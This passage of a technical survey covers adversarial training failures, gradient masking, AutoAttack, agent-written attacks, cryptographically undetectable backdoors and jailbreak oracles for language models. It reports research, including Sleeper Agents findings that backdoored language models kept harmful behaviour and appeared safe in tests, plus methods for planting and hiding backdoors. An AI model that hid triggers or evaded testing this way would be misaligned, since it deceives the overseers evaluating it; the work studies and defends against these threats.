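Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255, and tracked its accuracy on test images. The collapse came around the 23rd pass over the data.

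| Accuracy on attacked test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |

Before the collapse, FGSM missed at least 6% of the errors that PGD found, and afterwards it missed 87%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network had suddenly become twice as robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the direction of the gradient at each image with its direction at a random point in the surrounding ball. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. This cosine fell sharply at the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD while using less computation. They also produced the collapse in a network with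 only one convolutional layer, where even a single filter could make the loss highly nonlinear around an image.

### What prevents the collapse

Wong and colleagues found that small changes to the attack determine whether training collapses. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, then tested it against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
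|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

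Accuracy on clean images does not reveal this failure, since the two networks that collapsed completely did about as well on those images as the best of the others. With a random start and a step of 10/255, FGSM training came within five percentage points of PGD training and took 12 minutes instead of 69.

Wong and colleagues concluded that a rough attack is good enough for training, as long as its perturbations cover the whole ball, not only its corners. They checked this with an exact solver on small MNIST networks, allowing perturbations of up to 0.1. The solver certified 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy problem.

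Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected the explanation that a random start helps by covering the ball. They ran PGD training with every perturbation forced into a corner of the ball, and the network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations shorter. Part of the step cancels the random starting offset, and the projection cuts off whatever goes beyond the ball. A step of 10/255 from a random point produces a perturbation about as long as a step of 7/255 from the original image. Over a shorter distance, the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM better approximates the worst-case perturbation. When they used a step of 7/255 without a random start, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with one.

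On this account, a random start only postpones the problem, and experiments support that. A random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero again at 10/255. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

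The simplest remedy is to run PGD on a small batch of training images from time to time and stop training when accuracy drops. This leaves a usable but undertrained network, as the early stopping row shows. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins, then returns to FGSM. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust.

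Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point differ in direction. This keeps the loss close to linear, as FGSM requires. Of the fast methods they compared, only GradAlign avoided the collapse at large radii, and its results were close to those of ten-step PGD. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several later methods that change the starting point, including N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise and skips the projection, and FGSM-MEP, which bases the starting point on perturbations from earlier passes. According to the same paper, none of these methods comes with an adequate explanation of why the collapse happens.

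### Defences that hide their gradients

Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental form of gradient masking, in which successful perturbations still exist but the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Some defences mask gradients because of how they are built, often without their designers noticing.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. The image has one pixel, with value 0.3, which an adversary may change by up to 0.3, and the score is 0.55 minus the rounded value. Successful perturbations exist, because any pixel value from 0.55 to 0.6 rounds to 0.6 and makes the score negative. But a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixel.

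An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the score and leaving it out when computing the gradient. The gradient is then −1, and the attack moves to 0.6 and succeeds. The network would have misclassified almost exactly the same inputs without the rounding, so the defence stopped one attack without making the network more robust. Defences that alter the image at random cause a similar problem, because each gradient reflects a single random draw. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many draws.

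*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences that had appeared at one machine-learning conference and showed how common the problem was. It broke eight defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Tramèr and co-authors broke another thirteen in 2020, although the designers of those defences had already tried to test them with attacks tailored to each one. By 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. Carlini and his colleagues remark that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence publishable. Papers on attacks now tend to identify a new kind of failure and break many defences at once.

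Most of these breaks used adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. For example, the defence MagNet relies on a model of what genuine images look like. As Marro and Lombardi recount, Carlini and Wagner broke it by searching for images that the network misclassified and that MagNet also classified as genuine. PGD aimed at the network alone would have optimised only for misclassification.

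A perfect attack oracle is adaptive by definition, since it must succeed against any predictor it receives. PGD also receives the predictor, but it searches every predictor in the same way, so good results against PGD carry over poorly from one kind of defence to another. An evaluation with a fixed attack measures how well a defence withstands that attack, and the designer has usually adjusted the defence until it does well.

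### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take expert work for every new defence. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench ranking, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020). It needs no adjustment and runs four attacks in sequence:

1. APGD tries to raise the cross-entropy.
2. A second run of APGD uses a loss that compares the score of the correct label with the scores of its rivals.
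3. Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the nearest misclassified point instead of the highest loss in a fixed ball.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradients.

Each part of AutoAttack addresses a known way for PGD to fail. APGD's automatic step size prevents a designer from reporting results against a badly tuned attack. The second loss avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and misclassification, and Square Attack can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite these tests as evidence that standard PGD training was still the best defence unless the developer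 had extra unlabelled data. Papers that had reported better results for other defences had overestimated their robustness.

AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure, so it does not rewrite a defence's rounding step or look for images that also get past a detector. Against a defence with unusable gradients, it depends mainly on Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and such attacks are often weaker than those that use good gradients. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adds that AutoAttack does not estimate how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

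It also tests a single radius at a time, and rankings can depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius for 20 CIFAR-10 networks, measuring input changes by Euclidean distance, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking.

### AI agents that write attacks

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defences was to write code by hand for each one. AI agents can now do some of this work, and Carlini and his colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how much. They searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations, from 46 papers, to run. Most of the other implementations they tried failed, often because of outdated software. They added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

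The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image. It succeeds if its altered images reduce the defence's accuracy to less than half of the original. A program can score the result automatically by checking that each image is within the limit and then running the defence on it.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, agents followed the steps a human attacker would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model at the time on the 51 research defences, and the table shows how many of them it got through at each step.

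| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output in a usable form | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Average accuracy across the 51 defences fell from 85.8% to 63.5%. Many of the agent's failures involved gradients. In one case, it made up a gradient for a step that had none. It used the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had gradients that didn't help it find adversarial examples, the agent never found a fix. Old software was also an obstacle, as no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

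The scores had risen by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the conference version.

| Attacker | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Performance on course exercises is therefore a poor guide to performance on real code. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now. Breaking a defence in the benchmark is also weaker evidence against the defence than a published break, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned versions of the original.

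Agents have since begun to improve attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new attacks on language models, producing attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every new defence should be tested against this kind of automated search. This would make adaptive testing much cheaper. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. But an agent's failure to find an attack still doesn't prove that a network is robust, and training the network against the agent's attacks would again reward any change that makes those attacks fail, whether or not it makes the network more robust.

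### Whether attacks have converged

AutoAdvExBench includes only a few variants of adversarial training, because Carlini and his colleagues expected that an attack on one would probably work on the rest. A defender of adversarial training could point out that most of the many broken defences hid their gradients or relied on detectors. For image networks trained with PGD alone, new attacks find hardly any errors that older ones missed, so perhaps few remain. The margin-based attack BETA, for example, gave almost the same results as AutoAttack.

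In a larger test, Scionis and colleagues combined attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation and used 17 networks to choose the best combinations. They compared these with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images for each network and up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average when they limited the largest change to any pixel, but weaker by 1.5 points when they limited the Euclidean distance.

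The results for individual networks show a pattern that is not visible in the averages. The table gives accuracy under attack for three of these networks, labeled as in the paper.

| Network | Distance used in training | Distance used in the attack | AutoAttack | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 (CIFAR-10) | Largest pixel change | Largest pixel change | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| C19 (CIFAR-10) | Largest pixel change | Euclidean | 71.1% | 70.3% |
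| C11 (CIFAR-10) | Euclidean | Euclidean | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| I3 (ImageNet) | Largest pixel change | Largest pixel change | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| I3 (ImageNet) | Largest pixel change | Euclidean | 20.3% | 15.5% |

AutoAttack and the new combination give similar results when the attack uses the same distance as the training. Across the 22 networks trained to withstand limited changes to each pixel, the new combination found at most 0.5 points more error than AutoAttack under that limit. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only for Euclidean distance, it found no more error than AutoAttack under Euclidean attacks, even though Scionis and colleagues had used those networks to choose the combination.

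The attacks no longer agree when the perturbation is measured with a different distance. Under the Euclidean limit, AutoAttack failed to fool the ImageNet network I3 on 203 of the 1,000 images, and the new combination fooled it on at least 48 of those. The claim that attacks have converged therefore holds for the standard test, but AutoAttack can still miss many errors outside it.

The RobustBench ranking gives developers a reason to favour networks on which AutoAttack misses errors. The close agreement on the standard test suggests that this has not yet distorted the results much. However, the new combination also relies heavily on gradients and includes a version of APGD, so it may miss the same errors. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't properly evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

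On some small MNIST networks, exact solvers found many errors that PGD had missed. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, and the steady results over six years make a similar gap unlikely for ordinary adversarially trained networks. But exact solvers are too slow to measure how many errors AutoAttack misses in the large networks on the leaderboard.

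## Hidden backdoors that no efficient attack can find

When an attack misses a successful perturbation because its search is too short or too local, a better search can find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) constructed classifiers for which no practical improvement to the search is enough. Every input has a successful perturbation, but finding one without a secret key would require breaking a standard cryptographic tool.

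Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver a classifier that passes all the bank's tests but contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that gets any application approved after a few tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. Only the company knows which changes work, and it could sell that information to applicants.

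### A signature check inside a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor that uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The classifier checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. If all $n$ results match their secret bits, it outputs whatever label the company has encoded in one further number. An ordinary input matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but someone who knows the bits can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But the secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads its weights can use the backdoor too.

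Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has a private key, which is used to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, even someone who has seen many signed messages cannot sign a new one in any realistic time.

The company treats each input as having three parts, $x = (w, b, \sigma)$. Most of the input is the message $w$, while $b$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ is the space for a signature. If $h$ is the clean classifier, with labels +1 and −1, the backdoored one is

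$$\tilde h(w,b,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b),\\ h(w,b,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To control the output, the company sets $b$ for the label it wants, signs $(w,b)$ with the private key and writes the signature into $\sigma$. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 512-bit signature would fit into the last bits of 512 of the 3,072 pixel values. Including $b$, at most 513 values change, each by one step out of 255. Attacks on CIFAR-10 can usually change every value by up to eight steps.

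An ordinary image has almost no chance of containing a valid signature, so $\tilde h$ is as accurate as $h$ on unaltered images. But even if the robust risk of $h$ was zero, the robust risk of $\tilde h$ is 100%, because the company can alter any image to make $\tilde h$ mislabel it.

Further training by the bank is unlikely to remove the backdoor. On every input the bank can produce, the signature check fails and contributes nothing to the output. In most natural versions of the construction, the gradient for the weights inside the check is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them. Adversarial training has the same problem, because its attack can't find the inputs that would activate the check either.

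### Why an efficient perfect oracle cannot exist

In cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which here includes the length of the keys. Suppose an efficient perfect attack oracle existed. Take an example $(x,y)$ on which $h$ is robust, and let $U(x)$ be large enough to contain the signed versions of $x$.

1. Given $h$, the oracle issues a certificate.
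2. Given $\tilde h$, the oracle has to return some $z$ in $U(x)$ with $\tilde h(z) \ne y$, because the company could produce such a point by signing.
3. Since $h$ is robust on $x$, it labels $z$ correctly. The two classifiers therefore disagree at $z$.
4. They can disagree only where the input contains a valid signature. The oracle has therefore forged a signature without the private key, which contradicts the security of the scheme.

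If the oracle can only query the classifier, the first two steps already give a contradiction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the signature backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. An oracle that certified one and returned a counterexample for the other would tell them apart.

Black-box undetectability doesn't cover attacks such as PGD, which also use the weights. Someone who inspects the weights may well recognize the signature check. The last two steps cover this case, because knowing the check is there doesn't help anyone produce a signature that passes it.

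The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved this, but most of cryptography depends on it, and it is enough to build secure signature schemes. The argument also assumes that the oracle must accept networks containing a signature check, so an efficient perfect oracle for halfspaces, for example, is still possible.

The result is stronger in one respect than the NP-completeness of attacking ReLU networks, which still allows that hard networks might be rare. With signatures, the company can generate hard networks at will by picking new keys. Any efficient attack has only a negligible chance of success against such a network on every input where $h$ is robust.

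A verifier could still protect the bank. It cannot correctly certify $\tilde h$ on any input that the company can attack within the allowed radius, so it would return "unknown" or run out of time. A bank that accepted only networks with certificates for most test inputs would therefore reject $\tilde h$, along with many honestly trained networks.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

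Goldwasser and colleagues also built white-box undetectable backdoors, which no efficient algorithm can detect even with the weights and the training data. One version uses a network with a single hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i a_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

in which training determines only the output weights $a_i$. The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random. To plant a backdoor, the company picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-periods, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the label.

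Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. To rule this out, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or demand proof that they are genuine. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a hidden direction that uses only a few coordinates and along which the data vary unusually.

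These backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the two to get $s$. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more basic weakness of the cosine version: an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the company can with it. The same attack must then work about as well on clean networks, since otherwise it would reveal which networks have the backdoor. A perfect oracle would therefore find counterexamples for both clean and backdoored networks, and its answers would not distinguish them. This is why the argument against an efficient oracle has to use the signature version.

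*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) constructs a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and hard to copy. The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. In this setting, the company obfuscates every network before delivery, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. It converts the trained network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. The bank can't tell from the weights whether the company planted a backdoor.

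| Construction | Networks it applies to | Undetectable from the weights | Hard to copy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | No proof | Yes | One-way functions |
| Random cosine features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer | Yes | No | Hard lattice problems |
| Obfuscation, Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, after obfuscation | Yes | Yes | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

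The guarantee for obfuscated networks applies only when they are compared with other obfuscated networks, so the bank could avoid the problem by refusing to buy any. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their backdoor to language models. A pixel value can change by one step without anyone noticing, but text has no equally small changes in which to hide a key. They therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. This construction is also purely theoretical.

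Other recent work targets networks used in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two constructions. One adds a backdoor to an already trained image classifier, again using sparse PCA, and the other hides the backdoor in a classifier's internal representations. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies its method to both convolutional networks and transformers.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor, which is almost undetectable even with unlimited computing power, instead produces pairs of distinct inputs, possibly far apart, that the network maps to nearly the same output. A backdoor that works through small perturbations could not be this well hidden in a robust classifier, because someone with unlimited computing power could check every point in $U(x)$ and find the counterexample.

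### Attackers with limited computing power

If no efficient attacker can find a perturbation, developers may not need to defend against it. Cryptographers accept this kind of security all the time, since an attacker with unlimited time could guess any key. On this view, the quantity to reduce is the highest error that any efficient attacker can cause,

$$R_{\text{eff}}(h;D) = \max_{A\ \text{efficient}} \mathrm{err}_A(h;D),$$

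where each attacker $A$ returns only points in $U(x)$. This can be far below the robust risk. If $h$ is perfectly robust, then $\tilde h$ has a robust risk of 1, but attackers without the key can cause almost no errors.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a defender can benefit from this difference. They start with a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but vulnerable to small perturbations, then change the learning problem so that every input carries a signature. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and labels the rest as before. An attacker can still find a perturbation that would fool the original classifier, but can't sign the altered input without unlimited time to try every possible signature.

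The attacker might instead replace the public key with one whose private key it knows. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that switching keys would require changing more of the input than the attacker is allowed to. They also constructed a two-label problem in which the classifier must label every input. Efficient attackers cause almost no errors on this problem, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time.

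These learning problems are artificial, and nobody knows whether image classification can benefit in the same way. Sometimes computational limits do not protect the classifier at all. Garg and colleagues cite a result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that, when an input's coordinates are independent, a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples by changing a small share of them. Garg and colleagues also proved that any substantial gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires hard problems of the kind cryptography uses. Specifically, if inputs are easy to sample, such a gap yields a way to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find.

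Limiting the attacker's computing power does not protect the bank from the company, because signing an input takes very little computation. The definition of $R_{\text{eff}}$ excludes this attack because it covers only attackers who don't have the private key. That restriction is reasonable for weaknesses that arise by accident in a network the bank trained itself, but not when the company that supplied the network may be dishonest. Even an honest company can lose its key, and someone may find a faster way to forge signatures while the network is still in use.

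A more detailed comparison gives the attacker and the defender specific computing budgets. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider classification tasks that a learner can solve with somewhat less than $\sqrt{S}$ units of computation. For each task, they prove that at least one of the following exists:

- an attack with a budget of about $S$ that fools every defender with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$
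- a defence with a budget of about $S$ that withstands every attacker with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$

If $S$ is $10^{12}$, the weaker side's budget is well below a million. The attacks in this theorem don't have to be small perturbations, but the defender must be unable to tell them from natural inputs. The defender may also flag suspicious inputs. A large enough computing advantage can therefore make up for the lack of a perfect oracle on some tasks, but the theorem doesn't identify those tasks.

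The result does not fully extend to generative tasks, where many answers can be acceptable. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task for which neither the attack nor the defence exists when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. They also showed that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that would defeat any fixed model.

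### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the company's perturbation, the original and perturbed inputs get nearly the same average, so the backdoor stops working. But a company that expects this can use larger perturbations, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. More noise also makes the averaged predictions less accurate.

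A company that wants to control the label of one particular input can also corrupt the network's answers throughout the surrounding region. The average of those answers is then wrong too, yet accuracy on other inputs hardly changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the network far from the suspicious input, an idea that comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs.

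Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 40, has the program compute 27 + 40 and 58 − 40, and then has it add the two results. The correct answers are 67, 18 and 85. The program gets all three right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

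The same method works for a network if the true labels are close to a linear function. The user queries the network on random inputs that each look like ordinary data but whose labels together determine the label of the suspicious input. The company can't have corrupted many ordinary inputs, because the user would have noticed the loss of accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors prove similar results for polynomials. For another group of functions, including shallow decision trees, they can recover an entire clean model.

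These methods assume nothing about how the company built the network, only that it is accurate, which the user can test. They also need the true labels to have a suitable structure, and the paper proves that no method of this kind works for every distribution. Photograph labels have no known structure that would make these methods work.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a user can instead recognize a backdoored input when it arrives. In its model, the attacker first chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces $f$ with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered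 function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can use the function's own answers on a small random sample to predict its answer on the new input. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the sample probably contains no altered answers, so the prediction reflects the original function. A mismatch between the predicted and actual answers suggests a trigger. The defender repeats the test on new samples and takes a majority vote. The best possible failure probability is $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, this is about one in a million.

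The prediction may take far too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class with an efficient PAC learner. But no efficient defence exists for general logic circuits of polynomial size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The trigger must also be random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

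### Triggers that adversarial training cannot produce

Paul Christiano had earlier argued that adversarial training could miss dangerous behaviour even if nobody planted a backdoor. In his deliberately silly example, a model behaves badly only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An attacker who understood the model perfectly still couldn't trigger the bad behaviour without factoring the number. Training would therefore never penalize that behaviour, but someone might factor the number after the model's release and trigger it.

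The attacker in this example may submit any input, not just one from a small perturbation set. As with signatures, the obstacle is that a perfect oracle for bad behaviour would have to solve the cryptographic problem. However, there may be no one who holds a key while the model is being trained.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit that looks for the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano argued that any part of a model that behaves intelligently must have been active during training, because training made it intelligent. A more plausible danger is a model that uses its general abilities to recognize situations that developers cannot imitate, and behaves badly only in those situations. Inspection tools might then reveal the relevant reasoning on ordinary training inputs.

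Christiano also suggested letting the attacker change some of the model's internal calculations. In the RSA example, the attacker could set the result of the check to "factors found" and see what the model does, without factoring anything. This would also expose an unobfuscated signature check. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* applies this general approach to models that perform well in training but behave unacceptably on some input.

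An attacker with too much control over a model's internal calculations can make any model misbehave. For example, it might take the part of a harmless model that predicts a hostile opponent's moves and use it to choose the model's own moves. It might also switch on a condition that no real input can satisfy, so training would penalize behaviour that could never occur. If the model is obfuscated, the attacker may be unable to find the right calculation to change.

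Experiments with language models show that adversarial training can also fail on triggers that don't use cryptography. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that stayed inactive until a trigger appeared in the input. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoored behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so the models appeared safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

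Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find without removing it, much as some networks learned to defeat a one-step attack without becoming robust. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase or a similar one. If the attack finds only similar phrases, training on them may teach the model to misbehave only on the exact phrase. The model then misbehaves on fewer inputs, but the similar phrases that might have led the attack to the exact one no longer trigger the misbehavior.

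## Attack oracles for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks much as they defend against altered images. An attacker searches for prompts that work, and the trainer teaches the model to refuse them. But language models rarely meet any of the assumptions behind a perfect attack oracle, which are a known perturbation set, a correct label for each input and a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same input.

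### What changes in the definition

Text has no standard perturbation set. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a training method of the same name, describes three that researchers use for a harmful request $x$:

- all rephrasings of $x$
- $x$ followed by any string of $k$ tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads
- a ball around the embeddings of $x$, which are the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens

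A model can be robust for one of these sets and fail on another. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter standard, output safety, under which the model must never give a harmful response to any prompt. The perturbation set $U$ then contains every possible prompt. This avoids an arbitrary choice of $U$, but no attacker can search all of it.

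A judge, usually a second language model, replaces the correct label. It takes the request $p$ and the response $r$ as input and outputs $J(p,r)=1$ if it classifies the response as harmful. Anyone can confirm an image counterexample by comparing two labels, but the confirmation of a text counterexample is only as reliable as the judge.

Language models also usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) therefore measures both a prompt's strength (the average judge score over several responses) and its success (the highest score). Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, and the judge scores harmful responses 1 and all others 0. The prompt's expected strength is only 0.01, but an adversary who tries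 it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Whether an oracle should certify the model on this prompt depends on how many attempts the adversary gets.

Finally, gradients are a poor guide for attacks on text. An attack can move a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but tokens are discrete. An attack on text has to replace the embedding it reaches by following the gradient with the embedding of a real token, which may be far away. *The Attacker Moves Second* adds that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and describes current gradient attacks on text as unreliable. These attacks are also slow. GCG, a widely used attack that adds a string of tokens to the request, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose 20 tokens, while the PGD attack in CIFAR-10 training takes seven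 gradient steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token strings.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

The closest formal counterpart to the attack oracle comes from Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Their jailbreak oracle receives a model $M$, a prompt $p$, a decoding rule $S$ (the procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities), a judge $J$ and a likelihood threshold $\tau$. It has to decide whether some response $r$ satisfies

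$$\Pr_S[\,r \mid M, p\,] \ge \tau(|r|) \quad\text{and}\quad J(p,r)=1,$$

where $|r|$ is the length of the response in tokens. If such a response exists, the oracle returns it.

The threshold has to fall with length because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If every token has a probability of one half, a particular response of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and one of 40 tokens about one in a trillion. Lin and colleagues therefore set $\tau(n) = \varepsilon L_n$, where $L_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of a typical response. In most of their tests, $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, which they describe as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. This is only a rough guide because the threshold applies to each exact response, so a model could give harmful responses fairly often even if each one was too rare to count.

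The jailbreak oracle searches the possible outputs for a fixed prompt, whereas an attack oracle searches the possible inputs. Robust risk for a language model would combine the two:

$$\Pr_{p\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } p' \in U(p) \text{ has a response } r \text{ with } \Pr_S[r \mid M,p'] \ge \tau(|r|) \text{ and } J(p,r)=1\,\big].$$

A perfect attack oracle would thus have to solve the jailbreak oracle problem for every prompt in $U(p)$. If the decoding rule always takes the most likely token, solving it for one prompt is easy, because the prompt has only one response. But if the rule allows ten tokens at each step, a prompt has $10^{20}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. Checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years.

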